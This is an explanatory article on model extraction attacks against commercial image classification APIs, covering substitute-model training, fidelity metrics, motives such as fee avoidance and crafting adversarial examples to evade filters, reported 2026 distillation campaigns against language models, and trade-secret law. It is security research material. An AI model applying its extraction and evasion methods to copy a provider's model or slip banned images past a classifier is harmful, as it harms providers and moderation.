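# Why image classification APIs are copied: cost, privacy and proprietary limits on access

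## What is an image classification API, and what does it mean to extract its model?

An image classification API is an online service that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. API stands for application programming interface, the fixed format in which one program makes requests of another. A customer's program uploads a photograph, and a classifier on the provider's machines returns a label such as "tulip", perhaps with a confidence score. The customer receives only this answer, while the provider keeps the classifier and the images used to train it.

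Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means building a copy of an image classifier from its answers. The copier sends in many images, keeps the labels, and trains a new model to give the same labels to the same images. Researchers call the hidden classifier the *target model* (in many papers, the victim) and the copy the *substitute model*. The copier uses the same interface as every other customer, so they don't have to break into the provider's systems. People want copies for various reasons, such as avoiding the provider's fees or preparing an attack on the service. Copying is difficult because queries cost money and take computing time, the training images are private, and the model is proprietary.

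### What a customer sends and receives

Amazon's Rekognition is a typical service. According to *DetectLabels*, the Amazon Web Services reference page for its general labelling function, the customer sends a JPEG or PNG file and can set a minimum confidence, which is 55% by default. For a picture with a lighthouse, a rock and the sea, the reply might list lighthouse at 98.46%, rock at 79.21% and sea at 75.06%. One object can also get several labels, so a tulip might be listed as flower, plant and tulip, all at 99.06%. The reply also gives broader categories for each label, boxes around some of the objects, and the model's version number. It does not include the network's design or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

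*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outputs a target model can return into three types. A *hard label* names only the most likely class. *Confidence scores*, or soft labels, give a probability for every class, so a photograph of a husky might return husky 0.70, wolf 0.25, malamute 0.05. An *explanation* comes with a label or scores and marks the parts of the picture that most influenced them. Google has offered explanations for custom classifiers. Google Cloud's *Configure visualization settings for AutoML image classification* describes an overlay that highlights the pixels or regions behind a prediction, such as the shape of a dog's face.

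The type of answer matters to a copier because some types carry more information than others. The husky scores show that the photograph is close to the border with "wolf", but the label "husky" alone would not, because the API would return the same label for a photograph classified with complete confidence.

Commercial answers fit this scheme only loosely. Research papers usually assume a fixed list of classes whose probabilities add up to one. Rekognition leaves out every label under the threshold, and the tulip's three scores of 99 do not add up to 100 because the same object is a flower, a plant and a tulip. Google Cloud's Vision API gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and returns ten labels by default. A classifier that a customer has trained to choose from a fixed set of classes is closer to what the papers assume. However, Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image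 classification models* describes the normal single-label answer as one label with its score, although the files from batch jobs list every category. "Confidence scores" in an experiment can therefore mean a fuller answer than a live service would give.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Providers sell ready-made classifiers, which they train once for all customers, and custom classifiers, which a customer trains by uploading labelled images. Amazon sells both: Rekognition's general labelling function is ready-made, and AWS's *DetectCustomLabels* documents the custom one, which returns labels in order of confidence. Amazon closed two Rekognition features, streaming video and bulk image analysis, to new customers on April 30, 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* states that the other features continue as before.

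Google's ready-made product is label detection in the Vision API, which could already recognise more than 10,000 kinds of thing in 2017. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record a new model for it in August 2024, and its *Vision API deprecations*, as updated in July 2026, list only celebrity recognition and an on-premises text reader as withdrawn. For custom classifiers, Google offers AutoML on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google shut down the older AutoML Vision product on July 31, 2024, in favour of the newer platform. In March 2026 Google Cloud deprecated the feature that produces explanations, and it will switch the feature off in March 2027.

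Microsoft is withdrawing its image classification APIs. According to its *What is Custom Vision?*, existing customers of the custom service will have full support until September 25, 2028, and the company will retire its ready-made Image Analysis API on the same day. The suggested replacements include a tool that trains conventional classifiers, as well as the GPT models and a managed generative service called Content Understanding.

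General vision-language models, which take images along with text and reply in text, now do part of this job, though dedicated classifiers remain on sale. Microsoft evidently expects the general models to take over much of it. Google ended AutoML for text and for video in the summer of 2025 and directed customers to Gemini, its general model, but AutoML for images is not on the same list of shutdowns. New general models keep appearing, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for October 2026 include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which accepts images as well as text.

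For a copier with a narrow aim, moving from a classifier to a language model changes less than it seems to. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the interface to a language model is natural language, and that the model returns text with optional log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to its words). If the model is asked to choose among ten dog breeds, its reply amounts to a hard label. A copier who cares only about dog breeds can therefore treat the service as a classifier, though copying everything else the model can do is a far bigger task.

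### From answers to a copy

Extraction starts with unlabelled images. The best are *in-distribution data*, images of the same kind as those the target was trained on. If these aren't available, the copier can use *proxy data* gathered elsewhere, such as photographs from the web, or generate every image artificially, which researchers call *data-free extraction*. The copier sends each image to the API as one query, up to a maximum called the *query budget*, and stores the image with the API's answer. These pairs form a training set labelled by the target.

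Next the copier trains a network on it, often beginning from a *pre-trained model*, a public network that has already learned from a large image collection. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output lies from the desired one. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy

$$H(y,\hat f(x)) = -\sum_{k} y_k \log \hat f(x)_k ,$$

where $x$ is an image, $y_k$ is the target's answer for class $k$ and $\hat f(x)_k$ is the substitute's probability for that class. Take the husky again. If the API returned a hard label, $y$ is 1 for husky and 0 elsewhere, and the loss keeps falling as the substitute's probability for husky approaches 1. If the API returned scores, the loss is lowest when the substitute outputs 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The substitute then picks up the target's doubts as well as its verdicts.

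Finally, the copier tests the substitute on images it was not trained on. Many methods repeat the cycle, using the answers so far to choose which images would be most informative to send next.

Model extraction resembles *knowledge distillation*, a standard way to compress a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student) by training the student on the teacher's outputs. Both can use the same loss function, but extraction happens without the owner's consent and therefore with less access. In distillation, the teacher's weights and original training images are normally available, and nobody meters the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that only some distillation techniques carry over to extraction, namely those in which the student is trained only on the outputs of a finished teacher.

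The idea of copying a commercial service this way goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), though its best-known attacks solved equations instead of training a substitute. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes its confidence with a known formula from the $d$ numbers in an input and $d+1$ hidden parameters. Each query gives the attacker one equation, so $d+1$ random queries are usually enough to solve for every parameter. The researchers copied two logistic regressions on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries. They also copied two decision trees on BigML, a smaller provider, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using a different method that traced the paths through each tree. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested.

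The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, so the experiments showed a weakness in the services without copying anyone else's model. They also tested withholding the confidence values as a defense. Extraction still worked, with agreement between copy and original above 99% for several types of model, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

None of this transfers neatly to a modern image classifier. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that for deep networks the equations become hard to write down, let alone solve. Work on images has mostly used substitute training instead. Of the 97 papers on stealing model behaviour that Oliynyk and colleagues gathered, 47 concern image classifiers.

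### What counts as a good copy

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly, as in "the copy is 85% accurate." *Fidelity* is the share on which the substitute and target give the same label, right or wrong, as in "the copy agrees with the original 87% of the time." A third measure, *transferability*, uses adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It is the share of those made to fool the substitute that also fool the target.

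Suppose a copier tests the target and the substitute on the same 1,000 images. The target is right on 900 of them and the substitute on 850. Both are right on 820, and both give the same wrong label on another 50. That leaves 80 images that only the target gets right, 30 that only the substitute gets right, and 20 on which they give different wrong labels.

| Outcome | Images | Counts towards the substitute's accuracy | Counts towards fidelity |
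|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 820 | yes | yes |
| Only the target right | 80 | no | no |
| Only the substitute right | 30 | yes | no |
| Both wrong, same label | 50 | no | yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 20 | no | no |

The substitute's accuracy is (820 + 30) / 1,000, or 85%. Its fidelity is (820 + 50) / 1,000, or 87%. The 30 images that the substitute classifies correctly and the target does not count as failures in the fidelity score. The two accuracies only loosely constrain fidelity. A target at 90% and a substitute at 85% could agree on anywhere from 75% to 95% of the images, depending on where their errors fall.

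Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) turned this distinction into three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In *task accuracy extraction*, the copy should perform the task at least as well as the target. This is the easiest goal, because the copy need not repeat the target's mistakes. In *fidelity extraction*, the copy should agree with the target as often as possible on a chosen distribution of images, including where the target is wrong. In *functionally equivalent extraction*, the copy must give the same output as the target on every possible input, even random noise.

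Recovering the exact weights is not on the list because different weights can produce the same output for every input, so no number of queries can reveal which ones the model uses. For example, in a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

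Functional equivalence is possible in principle, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that it can take an impractical number of queries. They construct networks that output zero on all but a minute fraction of inputs, which a copier can find only by luck. For such a network of width $3k$ and inputs with $p$ possible values each, extraction takes on the order of $p^k$ queries. Pixels commonly have 256 values, so a hidden layer just 30 neurons wide ($k = 10$) could require about $10^{24}$ queries. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, so it is weak evidence about the classifiers people actually train. The same researchers extracted the weights of two-layer networks, up to harmless changes like the doubling above, when they had outputs in very high numerical precision.

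*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment that gave the copier the target's entire training set and all its training settings. The best copy still reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, disagreeing with the target on about one image in fifteen. Perfect agreement is therefore a poor standard for ordinary copiers, who have neither the data nor the settings.

### The problem stated formally

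Let $f$ be the target, $\hat f$ the substitute and $D$ the distribution of images that the task involves, for instance all the photographs of skin that a dermatology service might receive. The copier chooses a set of queries $Q$, trains $\hat f$ on the answers, and wants to achieve

$$\min_{Q,\,\hat f}\ \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad |Q|\le B ,$$

where $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x)$ now stand for the labels that the two models give. In words: with at most $B$ queries, make the expected disagreement on images from $D$ as small as possible. The quantity to minimise is one minus the fidelity, or 13% in the example above. Zhao and colleagues express the choice of queries in a similar way, as a search for the set of at most $B$ images that yields the most information about the target.

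Cost enters through $B$. The copier pays for each query and for the computation to train a model on the answers. The provider may also limit how fast the copier can send queries.

The target's training images would be an excellent sample of $D$, but privacy keeps them from the copier, so $Q$ has to come from somewhere else. A substitute that agrees with the target on holiday snapshots may disagree with it badly on skin lesions.

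Proprietary secrecy limits the copier in two ways. The copier does not know the form of $f$, including the number and type of its layers, and so must guess a suitable form for $\hat f$. The copier also sees only the part of the target's output that the API releases, which may be a single label even when the classifier computed a probability for each of a thousand classes.

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but a live service can change its model. When Google introduced a new label detection model in 2024, it planned to make the new model the default after 90 days and keep the old one available for another 90. Anyone copying the API with queries sent before and after the switch would have collected labels from two different models.

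Someone copying a real service cannot easily measure how well the copy matches it. Measuring fidelity on $D$ requires images from $D$, which are private, and the target's labels for them, which use up queries. Labeling the 1,000 test images in the example would take 1,000 queries that could have been used for training. A researcher who trained the target already has the images and can get the labels without using up queries.

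## Who wants a copy of an image classifier, and why?

The kind of copy someone needs depends on why they want it. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes two motives. The first is *theft*, where the copier wants to stop paying for the API or to make money from the copy, and so needs high accuracy. The second is *reconnaissance*, where the copier wants to learn about the target, perhaps to prepare another attack on it, and so needs high fidelity. In the paper's example, the target separates crosses from dots with a straight line and misclassifies two of each. A thief would prefer a line that classifies those four points correctly, while someone doing reconnaissance would prefer one that makes the same four mistakes.

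Most published statements about motive come from threat models, the part of a security paper that describes who the attacker is and what they want. For example, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) lists the same two motives but focuses on theft, so it measures how well the substitute performs on the target's test images. A threat model helps readers judge an experiment, but it is not evidence that anyone has acted on the motive.

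Some people also have honest reasons to want a copy, and these cut across the division between accuracy and fidelity.

| Purpose of the copy | What the copy must get right |
|---|---|
| Avoiding fees | Correct labels on the copier's own images |
| Saving on data, labels and training | Correct labels on the task in general |
| Selling a rival service | Correct labels on customers' images |
| Fooling the target | The target's reaction to small changes in an image |
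| Inferring facts about training images | The target's confidence, including where it is overconfident |
| Running the classifier offline | Correct labels on images the user won't upload |
| Auditing the target | The target's decisions, including its mistakes |
| Testing one's own defenses | Whatever a real attacker would need |

### Replacing the service

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues listed three motives for copying a model, with avoiding fees first, then learning about private training data and evading detection. At the time, Google required owners who charged others to use their models to ask at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries. BigML's minimum was $0.10 to $5 per 1,000, depending on the user's subscription. The researchers copied two decision trees on BigML, and the larger one took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At BigML's minimum rates, those queries would have cost between $0.40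 and $20, and every later prediction would have been free. This is a best case for the copier, because a decision tree is far simpler than an image classifier.

Fees for image classification are low enough that only heavy users would save much by copying a classifier. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists Amazon's image recognition at $1,300 per million queries and Google's label detection at $1,500. At Amazon's rate, a museum with 20,000 photographs to sort would have paid $26, too little to justify building a copy. A photo-sharing site with a million uploads a day would have paid about $475,000 a year, if the same rate applied at every volume.

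Tramèr and colleagues also describe customers who copy a classifier they trained themselves. In 2016, Amazon and Google did not let customers download the models they had trained on the services, though BigML did. If a provider charges little for training and plans to earn the money back from later queries, a customer can train a model, extract it and leave. This customer already has the training images and labels, which someone copying a classifier usually has to obtain.

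Other copiers want to avoid the work of building a classifier themselves. *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls the lower cost of collecting data and training a model the main advantage of extraction. Jagielski and Papernot point specifically to labelling a training set, which is usually expensive, whereas a copier can get the labels from the target. A copier who already has many unlabelled images can send only a small fraction of them to the API by using *semi-supervised learning*, which trains a model on a few labelled images together with many unlabelled ones. Even with these savings, copying may not be cheaper overall.

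Copiers of this kind would be willing to correct the target's mistakes, such as labeling a wolf as a husky. They can also add labels from other sources, including a competing API, and build a better classifier than the one they copied.

A stolen copy of a classifier can perform almost as well as the original. In *Copycat CNN* (2018), Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues sent unlabelled photographs from public collections to several classifiers and trained substitutes on the outputs. Their substitute for Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service that recognised facial expressions, reached at least 97.3% of the original's performance. Most of the photographs were unrelated to the task, so the researchers did not need a collection of faces labelled by expression.

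A copy that performs this well could also be sold. *Model Extraction*, RAND's short guide to the attack, lists imitation products among the uses of a stolen model, and lost revenue and competitive advantage among the consequences for its owner, but it gives no example of an imitation image classifier. A rival service needs to be accurate on whatever images its customers send, which is harder than being accurate on one copier's own photographs. The rival's owner has little reason to want fidelity to the original, and some reason to avoid it, because shared mistakes could suggest that one classifier was copied from the other.

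### Fooling the original

The best-studied reason for reconnaissance is to make adversarial examples. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block banned pictures. Someone who wants to get one through needs to turn it into an adversarial example, and the easiest way is to calculate how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel. This calculation requires the classifier's weights, which the API hides, but the attacker can do it on a substitute whose weights they have.

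Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) put this idea into practice in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They assumed an attacker who could see only hard labels and had only a few starting images. The attacker queries the target to label these images and trains a first, poor substitute on them. To get more training data, the attacker shifts each image in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its label, which produces new images nearer to the borders between classes. The target labels these too, and the attacker retrains the substitute. After several rounds, the substitute's borders roughly match the target's, although it may still be a mediocre classifier.

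The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the substitute. One standard method changes every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\hat f(x), y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its label, $L$ the loss and $\hat f$ the substitute. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would increase the loss. The formula keeps only the sign, so each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the more harmful direction. Finally the attacker sends $x'$ to the target and hopes that it makes the same mistake.

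The researchers tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by MetaMind, a start-up that trained models for its customers, and the classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered images. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%. As in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the researchers had trained the target models themselves through the services, so the tests harmed no other customer. Handwritten digits are small, simple images, and the changes were large enough to see on close inspection.

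These results complicate the rule that reconnaissance needs fidelity. The MetaMind target classified about 95% of the test digits correctly, and the substitute only about 81%. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least 14% of the digits, yet most adversarial examples still transferred. The attacker needs both models to react similarly to small changes to the images being altered. Overall fidelity measures this only indirectly, so a substitute with modest fidelity can be good enough.

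An attacker can also search for adversarial examples without a copy by querying the target directly, which takes many queries for each picture. Building a substitute takes a lot of work at first, but the attacker can then prepare any number of pictures offline, where the provider cannot see the failed attempts. RAND compares such a copy to a training range.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote about evasion with spam filters, malware detectors and network monitoring in mind. Image classifiers do similar work. In 2019 Alibaba was selling a pornography detector alongside its general image labelling, and people who trade in pornographic images have an obvious reason to evade it. That makes evasion a plausible motive for copying a classifier, but it doesn't show that they would choose extraction over simpler tricks such as cropping or blurring.

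### Learning about the training images

A copy might also help someone find out what was in the private training set. *Membership inference* means working out whether a particular image was used in training. This could reveal a patient's diagnosis if, for instance, every training image came from patients with a certain disease. *Model inversion* means reconstructing an image, or at least a typical image of a class, from the model's behaviour.

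Tramèr and colleagues argue that extraction can be a stepping stone to privacy attacks, because many of them work better with full access to a model. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used full access to a face-recognition model to reconstruct an image of a person's face from their name. They used the gradient of the model's confidence to adjust an image step by step until the model was confident that it showed that person. Skilled crowd workers could then pick the right person out of a line-up with up to 95% accuracy. Someone with a faithful copy of a model could attempt the same attack offline.

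Copying some simple models can expose their training data. A kernel logistic regression classifies a new input by comparing it with stored examples, which may come from the training set. Tramèr and colleagues found that extracting such a model revealed significant information about individual training points. Modern image classifiers do not store their training images this way, so the result does not directly apply to them.

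Membership inference gives weaker support to the stepping-stone argument. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, trained stand-in models on data they controlled and observed how a model's confidence differs between records it has trained on and records it has not. They then looked for the same difference in the answers of models trained on Google's and Amazon's services. On retail purchase records, their median accuracy was 94% for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon one, compared with 50% for guessing. The stand-ins imitated how the target was trained, and the attack used the target's own answers from the API, so it didn't require extracting the target first.

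A substitute is also likely to be worse for this purpose than the original. A classifier tends to be unusually confident about its training images because it has partly memorised them, but the substitute has never seen those images. It can reproduce that confidence only if the target's answers to other images somehow convey it, and hard labels convey very little. Jagielski and Papernot write only that high-fidelity extraction *could* serve as the basis for realistic attacks on the privacy of training data. For image classifiers, then, the case for extraction is much stronger as a route to adversarial examples than as a route to private images.

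### Reasons that need not be hostile

A customer may also copy a classifier to protect privacy. A clinic might want the labels that an API provides but be unwilling to upload its patients' scans. It could send the API public images of the same kind, train a substitute on the answers and run the substitute on the scans using its own computers. The copy would need to be highly accurate on the private scans, and the clinic could check this only if its own doctors had labelled some of them. This use of extraction is sensible in theory, but there seems to be no published account of anyone doing it with a commercial API. The provider's terms of service may also forbid it.

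Auditing is a better documented reason to copy a model, though the evidence doesn't come from image classifiers. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues studied closed risk-scoring systems such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained one transparent model to imitate the scores and another to predict actual outcomes, then compared the two. Differences between the models suggest where the scores depart from the outcomes. The comparison also suggested that the public COMPAS data lacked some information the score depended on. An auditor of an image classifier could use a substitute in a similar way, for example to check whether it relies on the background of a photograph instead of the object. A substitute that classifies more accurately than the target can be worse for auditing, because the auditor will miss any bias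 it has corrected.

Developers also copy their own models to learn how easily others could copy them. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, reported such tests in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its researchers trained other models on Claude's answers, and those models improved greatly in areas such as coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than outside copiers had collected. The researchers also found that a copy can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The owner of an image classifier can run the same kind of test and use the real training images to measure the result.

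### Who has copied a commercial image classifier?

Researchers have copied image classifiers, including Microsoft's Emotion API. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) also aims to extract real cloud-based models with high fidelity, and *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) reviews earlier extractions of classifiers for facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings. In all this work, the researchers wanted to show that copying is possible, not to sell the copy or avoid fees, so their results are evidence of capability but provide little evidence of motive.

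There appears to be no public record of a company or criminal group copying a commercial image classifier through its API. The best-documented cases of copying for commercial gain all involve language models.

### The language-model campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without its consent, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed the campaigns to them using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure clues and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded by publication.

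Anthropic published larger figures in September and added further companies.

| Accused company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
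| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September account also describes copying without direct queries. SenseTime, which became known for facial recognition, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training.

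The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made their own accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it shortened development times and lowered training costs.

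OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, an internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company stopped the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for the link.

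China's government rejects the American account. An embassy spokesperson called the advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The six companies did not immediately respond. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li also object that the agencies published no evidence.

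In July, a White House official had made a narrower charge, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original design work (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Even Dean Ball, a critic of K3 at OpenAI, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out only 15 days before K3 (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

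The timing is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against the agencies' later allegation that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data in training, because a developer can add such data in the last stage. Anthropic's traffic counts are the most detailed evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a vast scale. Outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts, and the counts do not measure how much the answers improved any particular model.

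### What carries over to image classifiers

The campaigns make the theft motive more credible. If the accusations are right, companies with plenty of money and skilled staff still found it worthwhile to train on a competitor's answers. The accusations also fit the theory of theft, because the agencies describe developers who picked out the best abilities of several American models, and nobody accuses them of trying to reproduce Claude's errors.

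In its February account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic lists computer vision among the abilities Moonshot targeted. Asking Claude to identify what is in a picture is, in effect, querying an image classifier. Anthropic does not report how many of the 3.4 million exchanges involved pictures or what Moonshot asked about them, so this is at most a hint that someone has copied image recognition for commercial use.

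The economics of copying an image classifier are very different from those of copying a language model. A language model's answer can run to thousands of words and include a worked solution, which the copier can use to teach another model how to reason, while an image classifier returns a label and perhaps some scores. A general language model is also worth far more to a rival and has fewer substitutes, whereas anyone who wants a classifier for dogs or flowers can adapt a free pre-trained model. Sixteen million queries to Amazon's image service would have cost about $21,000 at the 2019 rate. A well-funded company could easily afford that, but the copy might not be worth the money.

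The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly because thousands of accounts sent huge numbers of repetitive requests about a few narrow subjects. Chatbot users seldom do this, but customers of an image classification API do it routinely. A shop that uploads 100,000 product photographs and a copier who uploads 100,000 photographs from the web both ask the same question about each picture, so a provider could easily miss the copier.

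## What do providers keep secret, and how much does secrecy hinder copying?

For commercial reasons, providers of image classifiers withhold the weights, the architecture, the training images and sometimes the confidence scores. Anyone with the weights could run the classifier without paying for queries. Knowing the architecture (the number, type and arrangement of the network's layers) would save a rival some trial and error. The training images can take great effort to collect, and Yu, Yang and colleagues add in *CloudLeak* (2020) that the law may forbid a provider to disclose them if they contain private information about individuals.

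Confidence scores are harder to withhold because honest customers want them. A shop might automatically accept every label scored above 0.9 and have an employee check the rest. If the provider returns only labels, a copier learns less from each answer, but the shop gets a worse product.

Model extraction does not reveal most of these secrets. The substitute has its own weights and often a different architecture, and the copier never sees the original training images. This matters legally because the provider has to show that the copier took something the law protects.

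### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets a similar test. Neither law prohibits a competitor from independently building an identical classifier.

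After a model leaks, its owner can still sue the person who stole it, and often anyone who knowingly received it. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore overstate the problem a little when they write that the owner can no longer protect the model by legal means. But once the weights are common knowledge, they are no longer a trade secret, and winning a lawsuit doesn't make them secret again.

Both laws also permit reverse engineering, which is a bigger problem for a provider whose classifier is copied through its API. The American act counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy among the improper ways to acquire a secret, but expressly excludes reverse engineering. The directive allows people to discover a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid duty not to. According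 to its recitals, a contract can rule out reverse engineering, though national law may limit such contracts.

Neither text mentions machine learning. A copier could argue that sending pictures to a public service and studying the answers is a way of testing a product. The provider could reply that customers possess only the classifier's answers, never the classifier. An American appeals court considered a comparable problem in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), where a bot had collected millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that even though anyone could look up a single quote, taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database that produced them. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes were part of the database, whereas labels are not part of a classifier's weights.

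How the copier got access may matter more. Misrepresentation is an improper means under the American act, so using fraudulent accounts, like those Anthropic described in its complaints about copied language models, would weaken a reverse engineering defense. A copier who opened one account under their own name would have a stronger defense.

Providers also use contracts to limit copying. Amazon Web Services has long barred customers from using its AI services, including Rekognition, to develop or improve a similar or competing product, and its general customer agreement prohibits reverse engineering. Google Cloud's terms have included a similar ban for its machine-learning services. These clauses clearly cover someone who copies a classifier to sell a rival one. It is less clear whether they cover a clinic that wants a private copy for its own scans, although "similar" could be read broadly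 enough to include it.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If a customer breaks the terms and passes the API's answers to another company, the provider has a clear claim against the customer but a weaker one against the company. The provider also has to discover the copying first, and a substitute running on a private server leaves little evidence.

### Hiding the confidence scores

In a task with 256 classes, a full set of scores has 255 independent numbers, because the scores add up to one, while a hard label is just one of 256 names. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes the usual view that extraction takes fewer queries with scores but can still work with hard labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that all six earlier papers that compared the two got better substitutes from scores. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box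 models via diffusion models* (2025) reports the same result for a newer method that uses generated images.

The advantage of copying from full scores rather than hard labels, which give only the predicted class, varies widely. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues trained five target models on different tasks and queried them with photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection mostly unrelated to those tasks. For each target, they trained one substitute on full scores and another on hard labels.

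| Target's task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy, scores | Substitute's accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

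Atli and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of classes, since a copier loses more information when a single label replaces a long list of scores. This explanation fits the two tasks with the most classes but doesn't fit the other three well. Hiding the scores reduced the copy's accuracy by less than one point on a task with 43 traffic signs, but by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes. The paper describes the loss on all three tasks with fewer classes as low or zero, which its CIFAR-10 figures contradict.

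Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, found that access to scores barely helped copying. They sent 50,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 training set to a target trained on that task. The substitute reached 81.44% accuracy with scores and 81.55% with hard labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 47.34% and 47.01%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

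The reason is that the targets were overconfident. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the target gave its top class a probability above 0.99999 and the other nine classes less than one millionth combined. Such scores are effectively hard labels. The other classes have almost no weight in the cross-entropy loss, so the substitute learns nothing about which of them the target scored as more likely.

Ullah and Khojasteh checked this by making the target less confident. A classifier computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class and then converts these numbers into probabilities. Dividing them by a *temperature* $T$ first makes the probabilities more even:

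$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

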